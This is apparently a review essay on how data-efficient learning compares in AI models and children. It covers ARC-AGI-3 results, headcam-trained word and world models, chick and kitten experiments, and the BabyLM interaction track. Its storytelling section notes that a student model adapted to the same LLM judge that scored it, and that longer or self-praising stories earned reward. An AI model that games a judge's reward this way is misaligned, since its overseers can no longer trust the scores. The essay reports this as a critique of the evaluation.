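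TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, according to reports that month. GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 percent of levels.

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves its earlier reasoning and compresses the history when it gets too long. Memory matters because a single picture has 4,096 squares, so 300 moves would fill 1.2 million tokens at one token per square. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game with the adapted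 setup. No frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

GPT-6 Astra had to discover the rules of new games to score 99.9 percent. ARC Prize found that it did so by writing down the rules in a compact shorthand of its own, which it used to keep track of the game and plan. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the score to the setup, which kept the model's reasoning but did not supply the rules. Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called the result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

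It is also unclear how unfamiliar the games were. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, found that strategies as crude as repeating one action work on the 25 public games, but official scores come from private ones. More seriously, developers may have trained their models on many similar games. The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles, because a Gemini model used their colour code (3 for green, 6 for magenta) without being told it. If the models did practise on similar games, their scores would still support training first and exploring later, but would be weaker evidence that models can learn something truly new.

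### What remains after the session

The scores show that a frozen model can learn by exploring. It can work out an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as most people, as long as it can remember what it has tried. What it learns is stored outside its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such agent, built on an open Chinese model, which scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests its guesses with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files. It never trains on the games it is tested on.

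An agent could keep such files and read them the next day, which may be enough for a rule like "the blue tile opens the door". It is less clear that notes can replace the general skill a person gains from playing fifty games, which helps with the fifty-first without having to look anything up. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure this, because it scores each game as a first encounter. A simple extension would have an agent play all 55 games of a private set in random order, with its files, and test whether it needs fewer actions towards the end. Putting the experience into the weights instead would bring back the problems of forgetting and lost plasticity.

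### The appetite for data

Training also still requires enormous amounts of text. A defender can reply that a developer needs to train the model only once. If a billion people use a model trained on 33 trillion tokens, that is 33,000 tokens per person, less than a short novel. This is a good answer for subjects that people have written about at length, but it does not help with subjects for which little data exists, such as what a robot's fingers feel when a cup begins to slip.

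Some researchers therefore want to find out how well a model can perform without pretraining. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, calls learning from few examples the most important problem in AI. He trained a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand of the foundation's original puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one graphics card. The model solved 44 percent of the test puzzles. He notes that every concept needed for the test also appears in the training puzzles. His result shows that a model can learn a narrow skill from very little data, but this model could only solve these puzzles.

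### Errors of perception

ARC-AGI-3 deliberately makes seeing easy, with plain squares and no time pressure. Models do worse on ordinary pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects.

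The questions come in groups of four similar ones, and the strictest score requires a model to answer all four correctly four times each. By this measure, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and symbolic questions from 55.1 to 97.5 percent, but its score on vision only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent. People did best on vision and worst on mathematics and symbols, while the models did the reverse. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that are easy for people, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

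The 73 percent partly reflects the mix of questions. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, and 58 percent of them include a picture, so questions with pictures would account for most of the errors even if models saw as well as they read. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8 percent of all questions correctly on a single try. Individual people answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8 percent of the time, and their errors were mostly slips.

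GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining errors appear to be systematic. If they were random, it would get all 16 answers in a group right only about $0.978^{16} \approx 70$ percent of the time, but it did so 92.4 percent of the time. It must therefore be getting a few questions wrong repeatedly, as one would expect from a blind spot. Supporters of developmental AI might say that a model that had handled real mugs would not have such blind spots, but the exam did not test this. On the vision questions in the same tests, GPT-6 Astra had a strict score of 73.9 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released less than three months later, scored 90.2 percent. OpenAI's models have thus become much better at interpreting pictures without physically handling objects, although counting mugs in a photograph is much easier than predicting how one will fall.

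## What machines have learned from recordings of a child's experience

Children learn from far less data than the models that can now count objects in photographs. One way to investigate why is to train a machine only on recordings of a child's experience. Children might need less data because they are born with useful knowledge, because they act, or because everyday experience is better training material than it appears. If a general learner with no built-in knowledge of objects or words, and no ability to act, can acquire an infant's early abilities from recordings of one child, then the models' lack of innate knowledge and action cannot explain the data gap, at least for those abilities. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the learner might be a poor one or the recordings too short.

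### Sam's headcam

Most of these experiments use SAYCam, a collection of nearly 500 hours of video from three children who wore head cameras about once a week between roughly 6 and 32 months of age. The best-known experiment, reported in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024), used 61 hours of footage from one of the children, Sam, covering about 1 percent of his waking hours between 6 and 25 months. The data included 37,500 transcribed utterances, with about 16 video frames for each. According to Popular Science's *How a baby with a headcam taught AI to learn words*, Brenden Lake, one of the researchers, wanted to know whether word learning requires inborn knowledge or can start from simple association.

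Their model contains two networks. One turns a frame into a list of numbers, and had already learned to do so from Sam's video without labels. The other gives every word its own list and averages the lists of the words in an utterance. Training uses a contrastive objective, which rewards the model for making a frame's list more similar to the utterance that came with it than to other utterances. Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, write the half of it that matches frames to utterances in essentially this form:

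$$L_{\text{frame}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(v_i\cdot u_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(v_i\cdot u_j/\tau)}$$

Here $v_i$ is the list for frame $i$, $u_j$ is the list for utterance $j$, and their product measures how similar they are. $N$ is the number of pairs the model compares at once. The number $\tau$, which Vong and Lake set to 0.07, exaggerates small differences in similarity.

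Suppose there are four pairs, and the first frame shows a ball. Partway through training, the similarities might look like this:

| Utterance | Similarity to the ball frame | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Where's the ball?" (the true partner) | 0.30 | 74% |
| "Dig in the sand" | 0.20 | 18% |
| "There's the cat" | 0.10 | 4% |
| "Up the stairs" | 0.10 | 4% |

The loss for this frame is $-\ln 0.74 \approx 0.30$. If all four similarities were equal, as they roughly are before training, each utterance would get 25 percent and the loss would be 1.39. Training lowers the loss by moving the frame closer to its matching utterance and away from the other three, most strongly from the sand utterance. It does the same for the other frames, and then for each utterance compared with the four frames. The training data doesn't label which word refers to the ball, or even whether the ball is in view. The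 model can learn the right word only because "ball" accompanies balls more often than "where's" does.

To test the model, Vong and colleagues gave it a word and four frames from Sam's recordings, much as psychologists test toddlers. It chose the matching frame 61.6 percent of the time across 22 categories, where guessing would give 25 percent. The model had learned from the pairing of words with what Sam was seeing, because accuracy fell to 26.7 percent when the researchers shuffled the pairs before training.

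CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images from the web, scored 66.7 percent on this test, only slightly better than Sam's model. The test shows little of the difference between the two models because frames from a camera on a toddler's head are cluttered, and a picture labelled "ball" may well also show a hand and a floor. Vong and colleagues then tested both models on pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, covering 64 words. CLIP got 99.4 percent right and Sam's model got 34.7 percent. Sam's model passed 50 percent on only 16 of the 64 words. Some of the others were rare in its training data, where "kayak" and "pizza" came up three times each and "ball" came up 481 times.

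The model also failed to learn "hand". People mostly said the word while Sam was playing in sand, so the model associated it with sand. "Toy" was difficult because toys look so different from one another, whereas Sam had one crib and it always looked much the same. A child could work out what "hand" means by watching someone hold one up, or by wiggling his own.

The results show that a model can begin to learn a vocabulary through simple association, using recordings of a small part of one childhood. They don't show that association is enough to learn a full vocabulary, or that Sam learned his words this way. The model also received written transcripts, so it didn't have to find where one word ends and the next begins.

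### More hours, more children and a built-in idea of objects

Vong and Lake used automatic transcripts of all the SAYCam video to test whether more data would improve the model, which had only 1 percent of Sam's experience. A model trained on the original videos with the new transcripts scored 56.9 percent. One trained on entirely different videos of Sam scored 57.1 percent on the same test, so the original result did not depend on the model having trained on the same scenes. A model trained on both sets, with about 3.5 times as much data as the original study, scored 63.2 percent. Adding more of the same footage evidently raises the score slowly, though the ambiguous test frames may also limit it.

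They then trained a separate model for each child and tested it on 41 categories from that child's own videos. The best models reached 51 percent accuracy for Sam, 49 percent for the second child and 43 percent for the third. After watching some of the videos, Vong and Lake suspected that the third child's parents often talked to each other about things the camera didn't show. Changing the language network made little difference, so what people said, and when, seems to have mattered more than the model's design.

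Two papers from June 2026 made more basic changes to the learner. Sam's original model went through its data many times, which no child can do. *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* reports that a model can learn which words go with which things from a single pass through the footage in chronological order. *Objects Before Words* adds some of the structure that proponents of core knowledge attribute to infants. Its model finds candidate objects in the frame, tracks them for a few moments around each utterance, and matches the words to the whole group of objects. This raised accuracy on a 15-category version of the test by 2.6 points over Sam's model. So a built-in bias towards objects helps, but on this evidence it accounts for only a small part of what the model learns about nouns.

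### Who chose the footage

A more serious objection is that these models learned passively from data that a child had actively shaped. Sam turned his head towards things that interested him, picked them up, and got adults to talk about them. Vong and colleagues acknowledge that his actions, attention and social engagement supported the model's success.

The child's body partly determines what the child sees. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) cites evidence that an object in a toddler's hand fills more of the view than one in an adult's, because the toddler's arms are shorter. Toddlers also look at simpler things than adults do, and what they see changes more slowly. Slow change helps any learner that treats successive frames as views of the same thing.

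In *Toddler-Inspired Visual Object Learning*, Bambach, Crandall and colleagues (2018) recorded toddlers and parents wearing head cameras as they played together with the same toys, then trained image-recognition networks on each view. The networks trained on the toddlers' views recognized objects significantly better than those trained on the parents' views. All the networks learned passively, so the advantage came from the footage.

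Chen Yu, a psychologist at the University of Texas at Austin who worked on that study, has since studied how toddlers learn words from picture books. Oppenheimer (2026), in *Baby Geniuses*, reports that toddlers learned a word more efficiently when they pointed than when they followed a parent's lead. Yu concludes that "our actions and interactions help create the right information to learn from". However, children may point at pictures they already partly know, which would make their pointing look more effective than it is.

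Sam's footage therefore shows that a machine can learn some words without acting itself, provided it learns from recordings of a child who did act. This is still useful to engineers, who can copy the recordings as often as they need. But it leaves open whether action explains part of the data gap.

### A world model trained on children's videos

Children can see that something is an object before they can name it. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained a model on 868 hours of BabyView, a newer headcam collection. The videos come from 34 children aged about five months to five years and add up to roughly three months of waking life.

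The model receives one frame, $f_1$, and a tenth of the small square patches from a second frame, $f_2$, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds later. It has to fill in the rest. Training minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the real frame:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert f_2 - \Psi_\theta(f_1,\, f_2^{\text{masked}}) \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\Psi_\theta$ is the model and $f_2^{\text{masked}}$ is the visible tenth of the second frame, about 102 of its 1,024 patches. These are too few to show what a mug looks like, so the model has to take the mug's appearance from the first frame. But one patch of the mug in a new place can show how the whole mug has moved. The training thus pushes the model to represent appearance and motion separately.

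Once the model is trained, the researchers query it by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions. To find the edges of a mug, they shift one patch of it to the right. The model predicts that the rest of the mug will shift too and the table will stay put, so whatever moves belongs to the mug. The method is "zero-shot" because it needs no labelled examples of mugs or edges. To judge depth, they have the model compare the views from two eyes, since near things shift more between the two views than far things.

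| Ability | Task | Result for the model trained on BabyView |
|---|---|---|
| Following motion | Track points from one frame to another | Competitive with the best specialised systems on real video, slightly worse on synthetic video |
| Judging depth | Say which of two points is farther away | More than 90% correct |
| Picking out objects | Outline an object of any kind | Similar to one family of specialised systems, slightly worse than another |
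| Predicting contact | Predict what happens when a hand moves one or two objects | Close to 100% in most of five categories |

The specialised systems had learned from labelled examples or synthetic scenes with known answers. The contact tasks covered whether an object holds together, what happens when something moves the top or bottom object of a stack, and whether a push passes from one object to another. V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, also came close to 100 percent when trained on its usual videos, but not when Aw and colleagues trained it on BabyView. How a model learns therefore matters a good deal when the data comes from children.

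When the researchers then trained the model on only 132 hours of video from one child, about 13 days of waking life, it performed similarly on most tasks. Its performance also remained similar when it went through the child's videos once, in order of the child's age, with some shuffling within periods of up to a day. This is much stronger evidence than Sam's vocabulary that one child's visual experience contains enough information for early perception.

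The model's success is weaker evidence that children need nothing innate. The researchers wrote the procedures used to query the model, and the one for outlining objects assumes that parts which move together belong to one thing, which is close to Elizabeth Spelke's account of infants' innate idea of an object. When Aw and colleagues used a simpler matching method to read the model's internal features, the model performed at roughly the level of other self-supervised models. The built-in procedures therefore account for much of its success. Aw and colleagues accept this, and suggest that evolution might supply such procedures as small fixed circuits while experience supplies the content.

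The contact test was also fairly lenient. The model was given the hand's final position, and a prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the real outcome than to the starting picture. No children took the same tests, so the comparison with infants is indirect. The model learned to judge depth first and to outline objects last, but Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects how hard each benchmark is. Their model also cannot yet handle object permanence, the understanding that hidden things still exist, because it works with two frames and has no memory beyond them. It learns no names for things, and its predictions become blurry when several outcomes are possible.

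### Adding touch

Headcams don't record what a child feels by touch, so Whitton, Wang and colleagues tried to recover some of it from the SAYCam videos in *Making Sense of Touch from the Child's View for Contrastive Learning* (2026). Trained volunteers coded 2,000 two-second clips by action, object, body part and setting, for example manipulating a spoon by hand at a meal. A Gemini model then coded the rest, producing about 264,000 examples of touch. To avoid giving the learner extra words, the researchers sorted the codes into up to 256 numbered groups, so that handling a spoon might become "touch type 4". They then trained a model like the one trained on Sam's recordings to match frames with both speech and touch types.

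Adding touch raised accuracy from 51 to 57 percent on a picture-vocabulary test with deliberately similar wrong answers, and from 84 to 85 percent on Sam's 22 categories. The model had some labelled practice for both tests, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier 61.6 percent. On Sam's categories, touch tended to help most when the researchers gave the model little speech. It made no clear difference to counting or locating objects.

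These gains may have little to do with touch itself. Gemini made the codes by looking at the pictures, and each code includes the object. Marking a frame "type 4" therefore hints that it contains a spoon, even though the model never receives the word. The touch codes also gave the model 168,000 more training examples, all without speech. A fairer test would give a second model the same frames and object groups but leave out whether the child was touching anything.

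Simulated infants can provide touch data directly, so researchers don't have to infer it from images. López and colleagues, who replayed a baby's movements on humanoids, also used MIMo, a virtual infant with touch sensors all over its skin. When they resized MIMo to match a six-month-old and replayed almost two minutes of the baby's movements, its joints were on average within 4.6 millimetres of the baby's. Each time the baby's hand touched its body, the simulator could produce the matching visual and touch data together.

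In *Infant simulator with an embodied caregiver*, Vaculinova and Hoffmann (2026) added a simulated adult caregiver to hold MIMo, a simulated infant. They recorded an actor cradling and stroking a newborn-sized doll, then had the simulated caregiver repeat her movements. The program records MIMo's visual and touch input, and whether each touch comes from the caregiver, MIMo itself or something else. To check the simulated contacts, they covered the actor in skin-safe paint and looked at where it came off on the doll. The simulation reproduced contact in most of the same places but missed contact with the head.

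In both simulators, the infant replays movements or is moved, and doesn't choose what to do. Vaculinova and Hoffmann note that real babies explore their own bodies, while MIMo's self-touch comes mostly from the caregiver squeezing its limbs together. For now, the simulators provide data, but what a machine could learn from it hasn't been tested yet.

### Newborn chicks and machines in the same room

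Researchers can't control everything a child sees from birth, but they can with newborn chicks, which can walk on their first day and grow up without a parent. Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, hatched chicks in darkness and raised each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For the first week, the only object they saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first thing they see and stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed that object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. The chicks tended to stay near the familiar object, even when the new angle made it look very different.

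In *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023), Pandey, Wood and Wood built the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around it to collect 80,000 images. They used the images to train vision transformers that started with random weights and no knowledge of objects or space. The training made the transformers' representations of images from the same 300 milliseconds more similar to one another than to those of other images. All the transformers then recognised the object from new angles at least as well as the chicks did, although the smallest did worse than the others.

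The chicks and the transformers learned from roughly comparable amounts of data. Pandey and colleagues estimate that a chick's visual system learns from about 430,000 images in its first day, or some three million in a week. The transformers were trained on their 80,000 images 100 times each, or eight million in total. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* that many of the viewing angles that were easy or hard for chicks were also easy or hard for networks that learn from the order of images.

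Unlike the chicks, however, the machines had labels. In the main comparison, a small classifier learned from labelled images of both objects at 11 of the 12 ranges of angle and was then tested on the remaining one. With labels from only one range, the transformers still matched the chicks, and with no labels they did better than chance. The central result therefore holds, but its strongest version depends on labelled images.

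Other chick experiments point towards innate knowledge. Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024), in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, raised chicks in a virtual world where nothing ever passed behind anything else. The chicks still passed tests of object permanence. Other chicks grew up with objects that moved to a different place while out of sight, and they too behaved as though hidden objects stay where they were. A learner that only fits its experience should have learned to expect these moves. Object permanence has some of the best evidence for innateness of any early ability, and the BabyView model could not attempt it. A general learner may be enough for recognising shapes but not for object permanence.

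### Movement and choice

The chick chamber can also help separate the effects of moving from those of choosing what to view. In *Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), transformers at first grouped objects by colour. After training on images from a virtual camera that moved at random in the chamber, they grouped new objects by shape. They did not learn to do this when the researchers restricted where the camera could go or look. For this ability at least, the transformers needed a variety of views, and random movement was enough to provide it.

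Machines that moved for themselves did worse. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition*, Pak, Lee and colleagues (2023) put reinforcement learning agents with intrinsic motivation in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers. Like chicks, the agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with, but tended to recognise it only from familiar angles. The agents had to learn to see and move at the same time, and nobody trained a classifier to read out what they had learned, so the result doesn't show that acting is useless.

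A better test would use the same learner in every condition and change only who chose the footage. One learner would decide where to look and move, perhaps by seeking learning progress, while the researchers saved everything it saw. This footage should then go to a second learner with different starting weights, which will find different things difficult. An identical copy that made the same updates would learn exactly what the first learner did, so the comparison would be uninformative. A third learner would get an equal amount of footage from a camera moving at random.

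If all three learners did equally well, choice would explain none of the data gap for the abilities tested. If only the learner given random footage did worse, good footage would matter, but a learner could use footage someone else chose, as Sam's model did. If the learner that chose for itself did best across many runs with different starting weights, recordings of another child would always lack something. Repeating all three conditions with and without a built-in idea of objects would also test the innate part of the explanation. The virtual chamber is ready for such an experiment, and MIMo would be too once it can move by itself. Headcam footage alone cannot show whether choice matters, because it contains only what one child chose to look at.

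## Whether interaction teaches more than recorded data

The headcam models learned from scenes that a child had chosen, so their results could not show whether choosing helps. People who think it does often point out that a learner can separate cause from correlation by acting, but generally not by watching alone.

### Two rooms with the same recordings

Suppose a robot watches a lamp and a mobile in a nursery. A hidden timer runs half the time and controls both. While it runs, the lamp is lit 90 percent of the time and the mobile turns 90 percent of the time, independently of each other. While it is off, both figures are 10 percent. If the robot finds the lamp lit, there is a 90 percent chance that the timer is running, so the chance that the mobile is turning is

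$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

If the lamp is dark, the chance is 0.18.

A second nursery has no timer, and the lamp's current drives the mobile. As in the first nursery, the lamp is lit half the time. The mobile turns 82 percent of the time when the lamp is on and 18 percent of the time when it is off. If each observation is independent of the last, recordings from the two rooms have exactly the same statistics, so no amount of video is enough to tell the rooms apart.

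Now the robot gets a switch for the lamp. In the first room the switch doesn't affect the timer, so the mobile turns $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 50$ percent of the time, however the robot sets the switch.

| | Hidden timer drives both | Lamp drives the mobile |
|---|---|---|
| Robot finds the lamp lit | 82% | 82% |
| Robot finds the lamp dark | 18% | 18% |
| Robot switches the lamp on | 50% | 82% |
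| Robot switches the lamp off | 50% | 18% |

If the robot switches the lamp on 20 times, the mobile will turn about 10 times in the first room and about 16 in the second.

Watching can sometimes reveal causes. If the robot could see the timer, it could look only at moments when the timer was running and find that the mobile turned 90 percent of the time whether or not the lamp was lit. The order of events can also rule out some causes. But these methods work only if nothing important is hidden, which a viewer can rarely check.

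Watching a recording of someone else using the switch gives a machine much of the benefit of using it. If a person flips the switch at random and the video shows her hand, a machine that watches the video gets the same figures as one that flips the switch itself. Robot recordings that include the motor commands contain this kind of evidence, and so do the many written accounts of experiments in a language model's training text.

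Other people usually act for a reason, though, and the reason may be missing from the recording. If the person in the first room switches on the lamp only when she hears the timer, the mobile will turn 90 percent of the time after she does so. A machine that couldn't hear the timer would conclude that the lamp made the mobile turn. Recordings also contain only the experiments someone chose to run. Suppose one of a hundred switches controls a lamp. A learner that can set half of the remaining candidates at a time will find the right switch in at most seven tries, while a video of someone trying single switches at random shows the right one only about once in a hundred tries. So a learner needs data in which somebody intervened, and it can often learn faster if it picks the interventions.

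### The kitten carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein used ten pairs of kittens to try to separate the effects of acting from those of seeing. They raised most of the kittens in the dark for 8 to 12 weeks, then put each pair in a carousel for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and walked around inside a striped drum. The other rode in a gondola, which a linkage moved to match the walker's movements. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go past, but only the walker's steps caused the motion.

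The walkers learned to stretch out their paws as they approached a surface, and the riders did not. Held and Hein also placed the kittens on a ridge with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one, covered with glass, on the other. The walkers always stepped down on the shallow side, while the riders stepped down on each side about equally often. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the riders behaved normally.

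The experiment tested whether kittens could use sight to guide their movements, although it is often cited as proof that perception requires action. The riders could see, since their eyes followed moving objects, but they had no experience of how their own steps changed the view. They were like a machine that is trained only on video and then given control of a body. Such a machine would be expected to need practice. A machine trained on a robot's camera recordings together with its motor commands has more information to learn from than the riders did. The riders' quick recovery also suggests that a short period of action may be enough.

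Georg Ostrovski, Pablo Samuel Castro and Will Dabney built a machine version of the carousel experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained pairs of agents on Atari games. In each pair, one agent played, and the other, which started with different weights, learned from the same experience in the same order. The passive agents usually ended up much worse at the games, although their data included every action and reward.

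The likely reason is that a passive agent cannot test its own mistakes. If its network overestimates the value of jumping off a ledge and the active agent never jumps there, nothing in the data corrects the error, so the passive agent jumps when it gets to play. An agent that plays from the beginning would try the jump once or twice and stop. The result is good evidence that control over the data helps a machine learn how to act by trial and error. It is much weaker evidence about learning to recognise a mug or use a plural, where a learner's mistakes don't lead it into situations missing from the data.

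### A competition with a track for interaction

The BabyLM competition, in which entrants train language models on a child-sized number of words, has tested whether interaction helps with language. BabyLM (2026) explains that the word limit should encourage methods that need less data and produce better models of how people learn. The 2025 edition had four tracks. Strict allowed 100 million words and Strict-Small allowed 10 million. Multimodal added pictures, and a new Interaction track let a larger "teacher" model respond to text written by the entrant's "student" model. The teacher could score the text, correct it or write new training text, but could not reveal its probabilities for the next word. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million.

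The organisers also limited repetition, because a child does not hear every sentence dozens of times. A model could train on at most a billion words counting repeats, or 100 million in Strict-Small, which is ten passes through the data in each case.

Many of the tests use minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one respect. A model passes if it gives "the dogs by the gate bark" a higher probability than "the dogs by the gate barks", so guessing scores 50 percent. The best-known set, BLiMP, covers grammar, and EWoK covers everyday knowledge. In entity tracking, the model is given a description of objects moving between boxes and has to identify what a box now contains. Other tests compare models with people, for example by checking whether people read more slowly at words to which the model gives a low probability.

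The competition received 32 models, ten of them in the Interaction track. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that curricula were the most popular approach, as in earlier years, but new architectures and training objectives worked best. Scores were generally higher in the Strict track than in the Interaction track, even though interaction allowed extra help. The table shows some of the models trained under the 100-million-word limit. GPT-BERT, which won the previous year, learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones.

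| Model | Teacher | Likeness to people | Language tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-BERT, best version | No | 24.2 | 62.7 | 43.5 |
| BLaLM, a workshop model | No | 23.6 | 54.4 | 39.0 |
| Interaction winner | Yes | 20.8 | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| Organisers' interaction baseline | Yes | 20.4 | 54.1 | 37.3 |
| Strict winner, likeness to people | No | 20.4 | 52.9 | 36.6 |
| Plain GPT-2 | No | 17.1 | 55.4 | 36.2 |
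| Strict winner, language tasks | No | 12.6 | 58.4 | 35.5 |

Gul and colleagues later wrote that no Interaction entry had outperformed the models submitted to the Strict track. None beat the best Strict model, but the Interaction winner had a higher average than either Strict prize-winner. Plain GPT-2 is a fairer comparison, because the two interactive models in the table use the same small GPT-2 design. They beat it by 1.1 and 1.4 points. Replacing GPT-2 with GPT-BERT, without any teacher, raised the score by 7.3 points.

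The 2026 edition dropped the Interaction and Multimodal tracks, partly because they had attracted too few entries. Entrants in the two Strict tracks may now use teacher models and images, and a new track covers models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese together. The rules also now count the words a student model generates, as well as those it reads, towards its limit, so practice uses up some of that limit.

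New architectures were still improving results in 2026. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) reports that a Strict entry with a redesigned attention mechanism beat GPT-2 on eight of nine tests and had the track's highest score on everyday knowledge. The exception was Global PIQA, which the organisers had kept hidden until shortly before the deadline, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). A single hidden test proves little, but entrants can tune their models to the tests they know about.

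### A million words of feedback

The storytelling model by Mayer Martins and colleagues won the Interaction track. They reported that one million words of input during feedback improved the model's stories as much as 410 million more words of pretraining. If that held for language in general, it would explain much of the gap between children and machines.

The student always received the same opening, about a magical tale in a faraway land, and continued it for up to 90 tokens. The teacher, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, gave the story from 0 to 3 points each for readability, coherence and creativity. The student then learned by reinforcement, with the reward

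$$R = \frac{1}{1.4}\left[\frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{9} + 0.4\,\frac{L}{100}\right] + r_{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ are the three scores and $L$ is the story's length. The last term, $r_{\mathrm{KL}}$, discourages the student from moving too far from its pretrained version. Without that term, a story of length 82 with scores of 1, 2 and 3 gets a reward of $(0.667 + 0.328)/1.4 = 0.71$. A story of length 90 with three scores of 0 still gets 0.26.

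Mayer Martins and colleagues gave this feedback to six versions of the student, already trained on between 20 million and 900 million words. After feedback, the version trained on 90 million words averaged 2.3 points out of 9, slightly more than the version trained on 500 million had scored without feedback. The headline figure of 410 million words is the difference between those two amounts of training data.

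That figure counts words read, including repeats. The pretraining text was only 90 million words long, so the student with 90 million read it once and the student with 500 million read it between five and six times. The feedback therefore helped as much as reading the same text four or five more times. It probably helped less than 410 million words of new text would have.

The million words of input appear to be the scores the student received as feedback. The student told 331,200 stories and received three scores for each, which makes 993,600 numbers. It wrote about 20 million words of its own. A child who told ten stories a day would need 90 years to tell as many. Training with feedback took 20 hours on one graphics processor, while pretraining on 410 million words would have taken about four. The method reduces the amount of text the student reads, but it requires a great deal of practice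 and about five times as much computation.

A bigger problem is that the same judge supplied the reward and measured the improvement. The student with 90 million words had 331,200 chances to adapt to this judge's scoring, while the student with 500 million had none. The 90-million-word student's highest-rewarded story contains the phrase "she had never seen a star light thunder escort", and the judge gave the story full marks for creativity. The best story by the most heavily pretrained student is about how great a story is, which may have raised its score. Mayer Martins and colleagues acknowledge that human ratings would strengthen their results.

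The competition's tests provide an independent check on the effect of feedback. In the student with 900 million words, grammar barely changed, at 77.5 percent on BLiMP. Entity tracking rose from 30.3 to 33.1 percent, as might be expected of a model that had practised keeping track of characters. The model's average across the competition's tests was about 37.3 before feedback and 37.6, the winning score, afterward, so feedback added only about 0.3 points. Most of the model's lead over plain GPT-2 existed before the storytelling began and may have come from different pretraining settings.

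The student trained on only 20 million words kept scoring near zero, so it could not learn from its scores which stories were better, while the length bonus rewarded it for writing longer ones. Language learning therefore can't begin with score-based feedback. Parents respond to a baby's first sounds long before the child can tell a story, and they use words, gestures and actions as well as approval.

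### Feedback modelled on parents

Other researchers have tried feedback closer to what children get. Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues trained a small model on 10 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers (*Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, 2025). It scored 56 percent on BLiMP, not far above guessing, while the organisers' interactive model, which was trained on a larger and more varied collection, scored 72 percent. But it was better at distinguishing a child's real reply from a random one, scoring 64 percent to the other model's 58.

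Padovani and colleagues then tried to improve the model's conversation in two ways. In the first, the model learned from recorded exchanges to prefer the real reply to a random one, and its score on a test of this rose from 64.3 to 68.4 percent. In the second, it wrote its own replies and learned from one of four rewards, such as a larger model's rating or the reply's similarity to one by a larger model. All four slightly lowered its score on the same test, to between 60.6 and 63.7 percent. Neither method improved its grammar. Only the recordings raised the test score, but the recorded examples had the same format as the test. The interactive training was also unstable, and the researchers did not search for better settings.

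Their results weaken entity tracking as evidence that Mayer Martins's storytelling helped. The model's score on entity tracking ranged from 16 to 36 percent depending on the reward, while its grammar barely changed. A three-point rise in one storytelling model could easily be a chance result of training.

In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) based rewards on real caregivers' responses to children. They labelled these responses in transcripts of family conversations, then trained reward models to predict which kind of response a child's sentence would get. For example, a parent who answers "I eat" with "Mommy eats too" has reused the child's sentence structure, which is more likely if the structure was correct. They then trained a small model, pretrained on speech to children, to produce sentences that would get each kind of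 response. The table shows the change in the probability that a sentence was grammatical, in percentage points.

| What the reward predicts | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Parent reuses the child's structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Parent doesn't ask for clarification | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Parent acknowledges the sentence | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Parent responds warmly | −3.8 | −3.1 |
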